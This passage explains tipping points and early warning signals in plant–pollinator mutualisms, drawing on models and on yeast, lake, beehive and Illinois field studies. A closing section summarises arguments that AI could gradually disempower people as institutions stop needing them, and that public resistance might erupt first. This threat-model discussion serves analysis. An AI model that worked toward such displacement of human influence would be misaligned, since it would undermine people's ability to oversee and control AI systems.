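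The behaviour of a nearly empty community explains the difference. When few species are viable, q is close to zb and b is close to (zq)^T. For T = 1 this gives b ≈ z²b, so above z = 1 even a few viable pollinators support a larger number, and the community can grow from almost nothing. It can shrink to almost nothing in the same way. For T = 2, b ≈ z⁴b², which is much smaller than b when b is small enough. At z = 2, a community with 1 percent of its pollinators viable can support only about 0.15 percent. The empty state is therefore stable, as extinction is for the obligate pair, and a community that collapses must fall from a substantial level.

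Clegg and Gross test the role of timing by merging all the steps, so that a pollinator keeps the same number of partners but needs only one viable plant at any time. The jumps disappear, and a longer active life becomes an advantage because it brings more partners. In the two-step case, the equations imply that the merged network would still have 83 percent of its plants and 95 percent of its pollinators at z = 1.857, the point at which the seasonal network collapses, and would decline continuously to zero at z = 0.71. A record that pools a whole season's visits can therefore make a community near collapse look almost intact.

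Long active periods also make a community more vulnerable to random species losses. In this model, removing a given share of all species has the same effect on the rest as cutting z by that share. A community that starts at z = 4 therefore collapses completely after losing 75 percent of its species if T = 1, 54 percent if T = 2, and 44 percent if T = 3.

Real seasons are less strict than this. A honeybee colony can live on stored honey during a gap in flowering, and many plants flower for longer than one step. Active periods also vary. In the networks that Clegg and Gross analyse, some pollinators are active for only one step, and the community shrinks continuously when the average active period is short. The jump appears only when that average exceeds a critical length. The danger is greatest where food comes in brief bursts, as in farmland where a single crop flowers all at once, or where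 warming causes plants and pollinators to be active at different times.

The same reasoning applies to any species with several needs that must all be met, even if those needs are not seasonal. When partners are scarce, the chance of meeting two needs at once is roughly proportional to the square of the partners' numbers, so a sparse community cannot sustain itself and abrupt failure becomes possible. If any one partner is enough, the chance falls only in proportion to their numbers, which favours gradual loss. Gradual loss is favoured only while the remaining partner is abundant enough to provide the benefit, which is why the obligate pair still collapses abruptly.

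## Whether collapse can be detected in advance

In the two-species model, the abundance of an obligate pair is a poor guide to how close the pair is to its threshold. The pair's rate of recovery from small disturbances is a better guide, because recovery slows as γ falls. Ecologists call this critical slowing down, and most proposed warning signs of collapse are designed to measure it.

### Slower recovery near the threshold

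Suppose a cold week kills a few individuals of both species. The gap between their numbers and the stable abundance then closes at the rate

α = x(1 − g),

where x is the stable abundance and g is, as before, the fraction of a loss that each partner passes on to the other. Crowding alone would close the gap at the rate x, but the feedback loop slows recovery and stops it entirely at the tipping point, where g reaches 1.

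After one unit of time, a fraction e^(−α) of the gap remains. If the weather disturbs the pair constantly, this fraction is also the lag-1 autocorrelation of the pair's total abundance, which is the correlation between successive readings taken one unit apart. The correlation is high when the pair recovers slowly, because much of the deviation at one reading remains at the next.

Variance rises for a related reason. Random disturbances of strength σ add σ² to the variance per unit of time, while recovery removes 2α times whatever variance is present. The two balance when the variance equals σ²/2α, the formula used by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*. Halving the recovery rate therefore doubles the variance. For the obligate pair with a = 0.3 and h = 0.1, the equations give:

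| Mutualistic strength γ | Stable abundance | Recovery rate α | Correlation between successive readings | Variance, relative to γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.21 | 3.93 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.36 | 1.87 | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.06 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 15 |
| 1.47 | 1.69 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 41 |

Most of the change in the correlation comes late, and it passes 0.5 only at about γ = 1.61, when γ has fallen nine tenths of the way from 3 to the tipping point. Close to a tipping point of this kind, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance, so halving the distance lowers the rate by only 29 percent.

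The last column assumes that disturbances are equally strong at any population size. If they are proportional to abundance, like a frost that kills a tenth of all the insects present, the variance only triples between γ = 3 and γ = 1.47, because smaller populations fluctuate less. Ecologists therefore often use the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which rises more than sixfold in this case.

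### Signals in simulated networks

Dakos and Bascompte looked for both signals in the 79 networks they drove to collapse by lowering γ₀. They added random disturbances proportional to each species' abundance, then recorded 100 time steps at the starting value of γ₀ and another 100 just before the first extinction. They repeated this 20 times and compared the average coefficient of variation and autocorrelation at the two points.

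The coefficient of variation and autocorrelation both rose in all 79 networks when calculated from the total abundance of the community. For individual species, the coefficient of variation also rose, but autocorrelation occasionally fell. These differences between species evened out in the total. The signals were similar when the second recording came ten steps before the extinction instead of one.

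Specialists tended to show the largest rise in the coefficient of variation. They were generally the first to die out, and their numbers reflect the fluctuations of only a few partners, whereas a generalist's many partners each add noise. Monitoring a few specialists would be much cheaper than monitoring a whole community, but it can produce false alarms, because a specialist may recover more slowly from disturbances when it alone is in danger, as in the 76-species example. Dakos and Bascompte therefore recommend monitoring both specialists and generalists. They also suggest ranking species by the rise in their coefficient of variation, since those with the largest rises tended to disappear first.

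All 79 communities were heading for an abrupt extinction, so this test could not show how often the signals appear without one. In the runs with δ = 0, where most first extinctions were gradual, the indicators still mostly rose, at least for individual species. Dakos and Bascompte also acknowledge that their simulated populations stayed close to a stable equilibrium and varied far less than real ones do.

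### Which species a collapse will take

Recovery slows more in some directions than in others. At γ = 1.47, a shortage shared by both partners shrinks at a rate of 0.10. If one partner is too common and the other too rare by the same amount, the imbalance shrinks at a rate of 3.28. Random disturbances therefore spread the pair's abundances mainly along the line on which both species rise and fall together, which is also the line along which the pair collapses. If the disturbances to each species are independent and equally strong, variation along this line makes up 68 percent of the total variance at γ = 3 and 97 percent at γ = 1.47.

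Lever, van de Leemput and colleagues (2019), in *Foreseeing the future of mutualistic communities beyond collapse*, used the direction of slowest recovery to predict which species a community would lose. They first used principal component analysis to find the line along which abundances vary most. They then checked which way the fluctuations were skewed, since excursions tend to be longer on the side where the threshold lies. The resulting direction gives each species a score, with a large negative score predicting a large loss and a positive score predicting a gain.

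The researchers tested the method on sets of 1,000 simulated records. In the main test, they redistributed benefits among partners so that communities lost resilience while their equilibrium abundances stayed the same. Counting individuals would therefore have given no warning. A prediction counted as accurate if it pointed the right way and matched the actual shift better than 99 percent of random directions would. Nearly all predictions were accurate when there was no competition among pollinators or among plants, but about half were accurate under the strongest competition tested.

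Strong competition can cause oscillations or chaos instead of a simple fall, and which species survive then depends on chance. About 60 percent of the shifts in the set of networks with the strongest competition were of this kind. Such communities may be uncommon, because fewer than 1 in 100 of the networks generated with competition that strong were stable to begin with.

When competition was low to moderate, the method often predicted too few losses before collapses that removed every pollinator, probably because the loss of a few species triggered the loss of the rest. The fluctuations before a collapse indicate the first losses in such a cascade but contain little information about later ones. The method still predicted the loss of an average of 7 out of 10 pollinators before these collapses, so Lever and colleagues suggest treating a large number of predicted losses as a warning of total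 collapse.

A more recent method is based on how species influence one another. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing Causal Network Markers to Identify Tipping Points ahead of Critical Transition*, divide a system's variables into a strongly fluctuating "dominant" group and the rest. They then measure how much the past of each dominant variable helps to predict each non-dominant one. Near a tipping point, the slow mode accounts for nearly all the variation in the dominant variables, which then carry almost no information about variables outside that mode. The marker is the inverse of the average predictive influence, so it rises sharply as this influence vanishes.

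In a simulated mutualistic network, the marker rose as expected, but it preceded growth in an invasive pollinator species rather than a collapse. The pollinators had been kept at low numbers until stronger mutualism let them multiply. In brain recordings from people with epilepsy, two versions of the marker together gave a signal in 92 percent of seizures, compared with 79 percent for an older marker based on variance and correlation. Each version alone gave a signal in only 68 or 74 percent, so much of the advantage comes from having two chances to detect a seizure. Bian and colleagues also grouped the brain signals by their variance during seizure onset, which nobody would know in advance. A tightly linked community poses a further difficulty because both species in the obligate pair belong to the dominant group, which leaves nothing to compare them with.

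### Signals without a collapse

Recovery also slows where there is no tipping point. The facultative pair declines smoothly, but its recovery rate drops from 4.93 to 0.30 as γ falls from 3 to 0, and the correlation between successive readings rises from below 0.01 to 0.74. That correlation is close to the obligate pair's at γ = 1.5, where the obligate pair is on the verge of extinction. The facultative pair slows down because small populations with low growth rates recover slowly.

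A gradual extinction can produce an even stronger signal. For the obligate species whose partner stays at a constant abundance, the recovery rate equals its own abundance, so the two reach zero together. The correlation therefore approaches 1 even though abundance never jumps. Simply counting individuals would give the same warning.

Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) report in *Anticipating Critical Transitions* that slowing down does not precede every abrupt shift and can occur without a tipping point. A drop in temperature, for example, can slow every process in an ecosystem. Variance can also mislead, because it rises whenever disturbances become stronger. If rainfall becomes more erratic, populations will fluctuate more even if they recover just as quickly. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) warn in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that many monitoring programmes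 probably face this problem as the climate becomes more variable. A change of measuring instrument can also raise variance.

### Collapses without a signal

Missing a coming collapse is the more dangerous error. A large disturbance can push a community below its survival threshold before the community reaches its tipping point. At γ = 2, the obligate pair can lose up to 92 percent of both populations and recover. The limit falls to 53 percent at γ = 1.5 and 28 percent at γ = 1.47. In a variable climate, a bad year may therefore destroy the pair before the strongest warning signals appear.

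Past recoveries can be misleading too. Scheffer and colleagues give the example of Caribbean coral reefs, which seemed highly resilient because they had recovered from repeated tropical storms. The reefs collapsed on a large scale in the 1980s after a disease killed sea urchins.

Rapid change can cause a collapse without critical slowing down. In this rate-induced tipping, the healthy state stays stable throughout, so there is no loss of stability to detect. This may matter a great deal in practice, because Hastings and colleagues note that the climate is thought to be changing too fast compared with the typical timescales of ecosystem resilience.

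In some models, warning indicators fall before a collapse. This happens when a changing condition narrows the range of safe abundances instead of weakening the pull back to equilibrium. Populations then fluctuate less as the danger grows. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes point out that a test for rising trends only would miss the decline.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that a real warning signal can also stay hidden until much later if the measured quantity mostly reflects something else. Suppose that counts of the obligate pair also vary with the weather, because insects are harder to see on cold days, and that this adds ten times the variance the pair itself has at γ = 3. Total variance would then reach 50 percent above its starting level only at about γ = 1.59, rather than at about γ = 2.3 without the weather effect. An observer who treated the counts as true abundances would also think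 the tipping point was further away than it is.

### Tests on lakes and beehives

Few long records exist for whole communities of plants and pollinators, so the best tests on real data come from other ecosystems. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton in nine lakes, some of which researchers had monitored for more than 30 years. They first identified which changes were critical transitions, meaning jumps between two stable states. Only four of the 18 records of total phytoplankton or zooplankton contained such a transition. In some lakes, one group went through one and the other did not.

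O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the indicators could distinguish records of approaching transitions from other records. The best approach combined several species and added new data as it arrived. Its probability of a correct classification was 0.59 with monthly data and 0.71 with yearly data, but the uncertainty ranges included 0.5, which is no better than chance. These results were close to a best case, because the researchers had chosen the methods for removing trends and seasonal cycles that worked best on lakes with transitions.

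A machine-learning model trained on simulated tipping points detected 92 percent of transitions in monthly data, but it also raised false alarms for 80 percent of the records without transitions. The study had 44 records with transitions and 242 without. At those rates, about 17 percent of the model's alarms would be correct, only slightly more than the 15 percent of all records that had transitions. After the data were rescaled, the model raised few false alarms but missed 88 percent of transitions.

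The newest test, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026), followed ten honeybee colonies in northern Italy. Parasitic mites infested five, which eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five nearly free of mites. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. The study used temperature because bees keep a healthy hive warm, and counting them is slow and disruptive.

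Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the collapsing colonies, as theory predicts, but they also rose in many surviving ones. To score how well an indicator separates the two groups, one can pair each collapsing colony with each surviving one and take the fraction of pairs in which the collapsing colony has the stronger signal. Chance would give 0.5. Variance scored 0.32 with daily averages and 0.53 with the full data, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66. With five colonies in each group there are only 25 pairs, so even the best score is weak evidence.

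Proverbio and colleagues also examined three colony models. In all three, the number of bees falls continuously to zero as mortality rises, much as the obligate species does with a constant partner. This may explain why the average was the better indicator. In simulations of the simplest model, variance and autocorrelation became statistically reliable only after about 1,600 days of data, and one-year records gave no lasting signal, however frequent the readings. Hive temperature was also an imperfect substitute for the number of bees, because it stayed steady in some colonies while their numbers fell.

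Neither study tested a mutualistic network, and the hive models lack the kind of tipping point that destroys the obligate pair, so the results do not rule out useful warnings in plant–pollinator communities. However, they show that a real rise in an indicator can still be of little use for prediction, which could not be learned from the simulated networks.

### What a usable warning requires

Ecologists must take readings often enough to catch the population while it is still recovering. If they counted the obligate pair every 10 units of time instead of every unit, the correlation would be only 0.07 at γ = 1.5 and 0.38 at γ = 1.47. Gaps and outliers in the data also distort resilience indicators, as *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* reports.

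Each estimate of variance or autocorrelation also needs enough readings, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend at least 30 to 50. With 50 readings, the estimated autocorrelation has a sampling error of about 0.14, as large as its whole rise between γ = 3 and γ = 2. This makes the early part of the decline almost undetectable. For insects that breed once a year, 50 separate readings could take 50 years, whereas the yearly lake records had a median length of 17 years.

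The decline must be slow compared with the time needed to collect these readings. If γ falls by 0.01 per unit of time, the true correlation passes 0.5 about 15 units before the tipping point. The latest 50 readings would then go back to when γ was about 2.1, and the older ones would weaken the signal. If γ falls a tenth as fast, the correlation passes 0.5 about 150 units before the tipping point.

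Predicting which species will disappear requires abundance data for every species in the community. To reduce the effort, Lever and colleagues suggest monitoring a few species for slowing down and surveying the whole community only once those species show it. Records from similar communities that did not collapse are also needed to estimate the rate of false alarms.

Ecologists can reduce some of these demands by measuring recovery directly, removing a few individuals and timing how long the populations take to recover. The obligate pair recovers half of a small loss shared by both species in 0.18 units of time at γ = 3, but takes 2.7 at γ = 1.5. This method avoids mistaking stronger disturbances for slower recovery, but it is hard to apply to a large community, and a careless experiment near the threshold could cause a collapse.

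Other kinds of data may give earlier warnings than abundance. In *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025) gradually poisoned populations of the single-celled *Paramecium*, and the cells changed in a predictable sequence that included slower movement. Lever and colleagues propose measuring how much time pollinators spend searching for nectar and how much they spend handling it, which would show how close they are to saturation. Such measurements could help estimate the strength of the feedback loop without waiting decades for its effects to appear in population counts.

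## What laboratory and field evidence shows

The models yield three predictions that need separate evidence: mutualists collapse abruptly when conditions slowly worsen, whole communities in nature do the same, and the extinction of one species causes its partners to go extinct. In the laboratory, a pair of mutualists has a survival threshold like that of the obligate pair in the models. No field record shows a whole pollinator community collapsing at once. Where pollinators have declined, ecologists have mostly documented smaller seed crops rather than plant extinctions.

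### Two yeasts that feed each other

In *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature*, Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016) grew two strains of baker's yeast genetically altered to depend on each other. One strain cannot make the amino acid tryptophan but releases extra leucine, and the other cannot make leucine but releases extra tryptophan. Each day the researchers moved a tenth of every culture into fresh medium, so a population had to grow tenfold between transfers to maintain its size.

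Hoek and colleagues could also add both amino acids to the medium, which let the strains live without each other. Alone, the tryptophan-dependent strain needed at least 2 micromolar (μM) of added tryptophan to survive, and the leucine-dependent strain needed 32 μM of leucine. They then grew the strains together at 16 supplement levels, from none to 200 μM of tryptophan and 1,600 μM of leucine, always with eight times as much leucine as tryptophan.

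At 32 μM tryptophan and 256 μM leucine, the strains coexisted, but the tryptophan-dependent one was less abundant than when alone. At 8 μM tryptophan and 64 μM leucine, both could live alone but did better together, so the mutualism was facultative. At 1 μM tryptophan and 8 μM leucine, neither could live alone, so the mutualism was obligate. At lower concentrations, both strains died out. Between these levels, there were also stages in which one strain gained at the other's expense (parasitism) and in which only one strain needed the other to survive.

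A short model predicted this sequence. For the tryptophan-dependent strain X and the leucine-dependent strain Y,

dX/dt = X[(1 − X − Y)(Y + s)/(Y + s + κ) − δ].

Here s is the supplement, κ = 0.12 sets how quickly the benefit of more amino acid levels off, and δ = 0.5 is the loss from daily dilution. The factor 1 − X − Y describes competition for everything else the strains need. The equation for Y has the same form, but 2X + s replaces Y + s because X releases more, and its maximum growth rate is 7.5 percent lower. Since the supplement is added to the partner's contribution, either can stand in for the other. The equations give these abundances, with the abundance of each strain alone in brackets:

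| Supplement s | Tryptophan-dependent strain | Leucine-dependent strain | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.43 (0.43) | 0 (0.39) | one strain excluded |
| 0.5 | 0.30 (0.38) | 0.10 (0.33) | competition |
| 0.15 | 0.14 (0.10) | 0.17 (0.03) | facultative mutualism |
| 0.09 | 0.10 (0) | 0.13 (0) | obligate mutualism |
| 0.082 | 0.07, then 0 (0) | 0.11, then 0 (0) | collapse |

At the poor end of the range, the stable state merges with an unstable one and both strains go extinct together, as in the obligate pair. The system also shows hysteresis, because a few returning cells can re-establish themselves only when s exceeds 0.12, where the tryptophan-dependent strain can live alone.

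Hoek and colleagues confirmed the threshold directly by starting cultures from 48 combinations of total size and strain ratio. At 1 and 8 μM, cultures that started large and fairly balanced grew to a stable size, while those that started too small or too unbalanced died out in the same medium.

Near collapse, the ratio of the strains in these cultures settled quickly at about one to one, while total numbers were slow to reach their final level. The obligate pair does the same. In rich medium, total numbers settled quickly, but the ratio was still changing after five days.

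The experiment is an incomplete test for two reasons. Each culture stayed at a fixed supplement level, so the experiment did not follow any single culture through a slow decline to collapse. Removing the supplement also made the strains more dependent on each other without weakening what they exchanged, so it resembles raising the driver of pollinator decline d_A more than lowering the mutualistic strength γ.

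### Enrichment also ended the partnership

Adding more amino acids did not make the partnership safer indefinitely. At the richest levels, the medium supplied everything the strains had been getting from each other. They still competed for the remaining nutrients, so the faster-growing strain outcompeted the leucine-dependent one. (Some cultures were still changing after a week, and the researchers estimated their final composition from growth rates.)

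In the model, this ending has no tipping point. The leucine-dependent strain shrinks smoothly, from 0.17 at s = 0.15 to 0.10 at s = 0.5, and reaches zero at about s = 0.73. The same two strains can lose their partnership abruptly or gradually, and the gradual loss arguably better matches a decline in mutual benefit. As the supplement increases, each partner contributes less to the other's growth, but neither depends on that contribution any longer. One of them is still lost, because only the exchange kept the slower strain from being outcompeted.

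That result depends on how much the partners compete. The two strains are genetically almost identical and use the same resources, unlike a bee and a flower. When Hoek and colleagues reduced this overlap in resource use in their model, the strains remained mutualists over a wider range of supplement levels, and some of the other relationships disappeared.

Evolution could also change the outcome. In further simulations, a strain that makes both amino acids took over when the supplement was scarce, and a strain that makes neither took over when it was plentiful. The original partnership resisted both strains only at intermediate supplement levels. The week-long experiments did not include either strain, so their results apply to partnerships that cannot evolve in these ways.

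### A measured tipping point in a single species

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, mapped the stable and unstable states of a living population, a single strain of yeast grown on sucrose. Yeast cells break sucrose down outside their walls, so each cell feeds partly on sugar its neighbours have released. Growth per cell was about 40 percent faster at intermediate densities than at low ones. Ecologists call poor growth at low density an Allee effect, and it gives a population the same kind of survival threshold as a pair of obligate mutualists.

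The researchers imposed mortality by diluting the cultures every day. At a dilution factor of 750, for example, one cell in 750 passed into the next day's medium. They tested eight dilution factors, each with a wide range of starting densities. At a factor of 250, every culture survived. From 500 to 1,600, dense cultures survived and sparse ones died out. As dilution increased, the stable density fell and the threshold for survival rose until they met. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* later used the same kind of growth model with new measurements and put the tipping point at a factor of about 1,505.

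Populations became vulnerable well before that point. Dai and colleagues grew cultures at dilution factors between 250 and 825, then exposed them to high salt for a day. Cultures at lower dilution factors recovered, but those at higher ones died out, even though the highest was only a little over half the critical value. Fluctuations in population size also became larger and slower near the tipping point, as expected from critical slowing down.

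This is strong evidence that a feedback loop of this form produces a tipping point in living cells, but weaker evidence about mutualism. Every cell belongs to the same population and both gives and receives the same benefit, so one partner cannot outlast the other, depend on it less or outcompete it. In a mixed pair, these differences decide whether the collapse is abrupt. The cultures also failed because mortality rose, while the benefit from shared sugar stayed available.

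Experiments with several species are rarer. Bascompte and Scheffer describe a small food web of one plant, two aphids and a parasitic wasp. Some replicates lost all their insects, but five times as many lost only one of the aphids. The web contained no plant–pollinator mutualism, so the experiment shows only that a community can lose species in more than one way. As of their 2023 review, no one had tested warning signals experimentally in a plant–pollinator network.

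### Colonies, populations and communities

Latty and Dakos (2019), in *The risk of threshold responses, tipping points, and cascading failures*, searched the literature for abrupt responses to stress in pollinators. They included both tipping points with hysteresis and sharp changes that reverse when the stress ends, but found only one observed case in colonies and none in populations or communities.

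The one case involved bumblebee colonies given small, repeated doses of neonicotinoid insecticides, which collapsed when the number of impaired bees exceeded a critical level. Honeybee colonies may have a similar threshold. When too many foragers die, younger workers replace them early, forage poorly and die sooner, so the colony runs short of food and workers. In models, the threshold is about 30 percent of foragers dying per day, but Latty and Dakos found no strong empirical confirmation. In both species, the feedback is between members of one colony, not between mutualists.

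Populations can also contain feedback loops, but these do not always cause a collapse, even when a population is small. In many bees, a fertilised egg becomes a female if it carries two different versions of a sex-determining gene, and a sterile or unviable male if the two versions match. A shrinking population loses versions of the gene and produces more of these males, which shrinks it further. Yet orchid bees on isolated islands did not produce more of these males, and an invasive population of Asian honeybees recovered its genetic variety after a severe bottleneck.

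No observed community-wide collapse of pollinators fits the models. A convincing case would show many species declining together after a small change in conditions, then failing to return when conditions improved. Comparisons of sites with different amounts of disturbance have instead found gentle declines in bee abundance.

Latty and Dakos suggest several reasons why no cases have been observed. Communities may have defences such as rewiring, which field studies have measured. Surveys may be too infrequent to catch an abrupt change, or species may respond so slowly that a collapse looks gradual. Researchers may also have recorded thresholds without using the search terms. These explanations are plausible, but the lack of observed cases is also consistent with such collapses never happening.

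### Half the bees gone from an Illinois forest

The longest-term evidence on a declining network comes from Carlinville, Illinois, where Robertson compiled one of the records that Memmott and colleagues used in their deletion study. *Plant-Pollinator Interactions over 120 Years* (Burkle, 2013) reports a 2009–2010 resurvey of 26 spring-flowering forest plants and their bees. By then, farmland had replaced most of the region's forest and prairie, and winters and springs had warmed by about 2°C.

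| | Late 1800s | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant species | 26 | 26 |
| Bee species | 109 | 54 |
| Partnerships | 532 | 246 |

Of the 532 original partnerships, 125 remained and 407 had disappeared. Another 121 partnerships were new. Of those that had disappeared, 183 involved bees that no longer lived in the area. In the other 224, both partners were still present but no longer met or no longer interacted. The team could trace 91 of these 224 losses to partners that now lived in different places or were active at different times.

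The pattern does not look like a coextinction cascade. All the plants survived, and specialist bees disappeared more often than generalists even though their food plants remained. The most connected bee in Robertson's record, the bumblebee *Bombus pensylvanicus*, had also nearly vanished; the team saw one individual in 447 hours of observation. In deletion studies, removing the best-connected pollinators first does the most damage, but the near-loss of this bee eliminated none of the 26 plants.

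A mutualism can weaken even when its species are still recorded. In a survey from the early 1970s, bees visited the flowers of one important plant, the spring beauty *Claytonia virginica*, 0.59 times per minute, compared with 0.14 in the recent survey. A smaller share of the pollen they carried also came from this plant, which suggests that they moved more often between different kinds of flower and pollinated it less reliably.

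The number of bee species visiting the plant was the same in the 1970s as in Robertson's time, but it fell by more than half over the next 40 years, so the decline was not steady over the whole period. Because there was no survey between the 1970s and 2009, the record cannot show whether the species disappeared one by one or in a sudden collapse.

### Which pollinators disappear first

Winfree, Williams and colleagues examined the order in which pollinators disappear from New Jersey forests and California farmland in *Species Abundance, Not Diet Breadth, Drives the Persistence* (2014). They measured each pollinator's abundance and number of plant partners at relatively intact sites, then recorded which species were present at 30 other sites with different amounts of human land use.

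Because rare species can look like specialists, the researchers also estimated diet breadth, the number of plants observers would see a species visit if they watched it long enough. This let them ask whether well-connected species survive because they eat widely or because they are common.

Pollinators with more recorded partners persisted better than average in three of four analyses. Abundance was the strongest predictor of persistence in all four, and diet breadth predicted little once abundance was taken into account. Winfree and colleagues conclude that real losses tend to spare the species that hold networks together, which makes gradual decline more likely. The one contrary result came from New Jersey, where the best-connected pollinators were the first to disappear as the natural habitat around a site shrank.

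The study compared places rather than following one place through time, and it left out species with fewer than three recorded visits at the intact sites. This exclusion removed about half the species in each region, including many that may be at greatest risk. The finding about abundance still matters for the models, which often assign risk by a species' number of partners, because a rare generalist may be in more danger than a common specialist. The near-loss of *Bombus pensylvanicus* in Illinois also suggests that being well connected does not guarantee survival.

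### Whether plants follow their pollinators

The loss of a pollinator leads to a plant's extinction only if flowers receive too little pollen, the plant sets fewer seeds, fewer seedlings establish themselves, and deaths then exceed replacements. Johnson (2007), in *The consequences of habitat fragmentation for plant–pollinator mutualisms*, describes reduced seed production in fragmented habitats as well documented. Lower seed production results in fewer seedlings in some cases but not in others.

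A plant can therefore lose much of its pollination without declining soon, or at all. If a meadow has room for only a hundred new seedlings, a drop from a million seeds to half a million may make no difference. A long-lived plant can also survive for years after it stops replacing itself. The 26 surviving plant species in Illinois could be secure, or some could be declining too slowly for a list of species to show it.

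Some plants in South Africa's Cape region seem especially likely to go extinct if they lose their pollinator. Pauw and Bond (2011), in *Mutualisms matter*, studied 15 species of oil-secreting orchid whose seed production depends entirely on one bee, *Rediviva peringueyi*. The bee is a generalist among these plants, so its loss would affect many specialists at once. Yet Pauw (2007), in *Collapse of a Pollination Web in Small Conservation Areas*, noted that no one had documented the predicted linked declines among specialist plants after a generalist pollinator declined.

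Deliberately removing a pollinator would be a more direct test than waiting for one to disappear, but it is difficult to do for a whole community. Bascompte and Scheffer mention a few small experiments in which researchers covered the flowers of an important plant with mesh to keep out large pollinators. Like the mesh that Traveset and colleagues used to measure dependence, this method can show how much partners need each other over a season or two. But a coextinction cascade would take several generations, and bees kept off one plant can usually feed on others nearby.

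### The dispute over thresholds in ecological data

Some ecologists doubt that thresholds are a useful general expectation. Their main evidence comes from 36 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) covering 4,601 measured responses to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and habitat loss. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure increased. If thresholds were common, responses should also vary more where some ecosystems had crossed one and others had not, and they might form two clusters. Variation changed significantly in only eight of the meta-analyses, three of which fitted a threshold, and none of the 36 had two clusters.

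Defenders of thresholds reply that pooling different ecosystems hides them, and the two-species model shows how. Suppose a region contains many isolated obligate pairs with h = 0.1 and values of a spread evenly from 0.03 to 0.6. Each pair collapses abruptly, but at its own value of γ between 1.12 and 1.75. As γ falls, 28 percent of the pairs have died out by γ = 1.6, 53 percent by 1.463 and 79 percent by 1.3, so a survey of the whole region would show a smooth decline.

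The sceptics accept much of this. When they applied their tests to simulated data, moderate noise was enough to hide existing thresholds. They argue that a threshold nobody can locate is a poor basis for policy, and that looking for one distracts from harm below it, since some ecosystems changed greatly even under weak pressure. Their opponents answer that abrupt shifts are well documented in individual ecosystems, and that people can act cautiously without knowing exactly where a threshold lies. In behavioural experiments, people who shared a resource avoided overusing it once they knew a threshold existed.

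The pooled data provide little evidence about pollinators. They cover ecosystem processes such as plant growth and soil respiration, leave out changes in the number of species, and come mostly from experiments lasting no more than a few tens of generations. They weaken the case for assuming that any ecosystem under pressure has a threshold, but the yeast experiments show that the right kind of dependence can produce one. To find out whether a pollinator community has a threshold, ecologists would need to count the same species at the same site throughout a decline, but they have surveyed the visitors to the Illinois spring beauty in only three periods in 120 years.

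## Arguments and models of how human–AI dependence would end

People and AI systems also exchange benefits, with AI systems doing a growing share of useful work and people building, powering, repairing and paying for them. Writers on AI disagree about how this relationship would end if one side came to need the other less. Some expect people to lose influence slowly, while others fear a sudden takeover or expect public resistance to interrupt the process first. Two recent papers model the question mathematically, so readers can check the equations for a tipping point.

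### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mainly because these institutions cannot function without human labour and thought. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of US output for over a century. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them educated and productive, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse orders.

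As AI replaces human work, institutions have less reason to look after people. People also become less able to press their demands, because a strike has little force against an employer who no longer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Companies and governments adopt AI because their competitors do and those that hold back fall behind, so the process doesn't require a plot by AI systems.

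Kulveit and colleagues argue that although the state could restrain the economy, and culture could restrain the state, influence between these systems can also work against people. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more. A remedy in one system can also shift the burden to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it can prevent poverty, but it no longer depends on its citizens' taxes, while they depend on it for everything they buy. If it also regulates AI-made media to protect them, it gains power over what they know and believe.

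Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy and have less say in how others use the rest. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

A slow loss of dependence could end suddenly, as it does for the obligate pair. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, the share of tasks that AI cannot do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. They consider the loss of human influence effectively irreversible and say that the tipping points beyond which it becomes critical still need research. Kasirzadeh, whose work they summarise, expects many small harms to weaken society until a single event triggers an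 irreversible collapse.

### Resistance before the end

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts assume AI will spread smoothly and with little opposition. They include feedback that reinforces the risks but omit feedback that would slow them down. They also treat people mainly as onlookers, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s.

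Jedlička proposes that people may act on what they expect AI to do before it does it, just as customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail, even if it was sound. Shared expectations help people organise, and their opponents organise in response. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy.

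When such reactions become strong enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI, Jedlička calls the result a "social singularity". It can come before AI reaches any technical threshold, because expecting the threshold is enough to cause it. For years, events could follow the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe, until unrest erupts with little warning. The unrest might halt AI development, but a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

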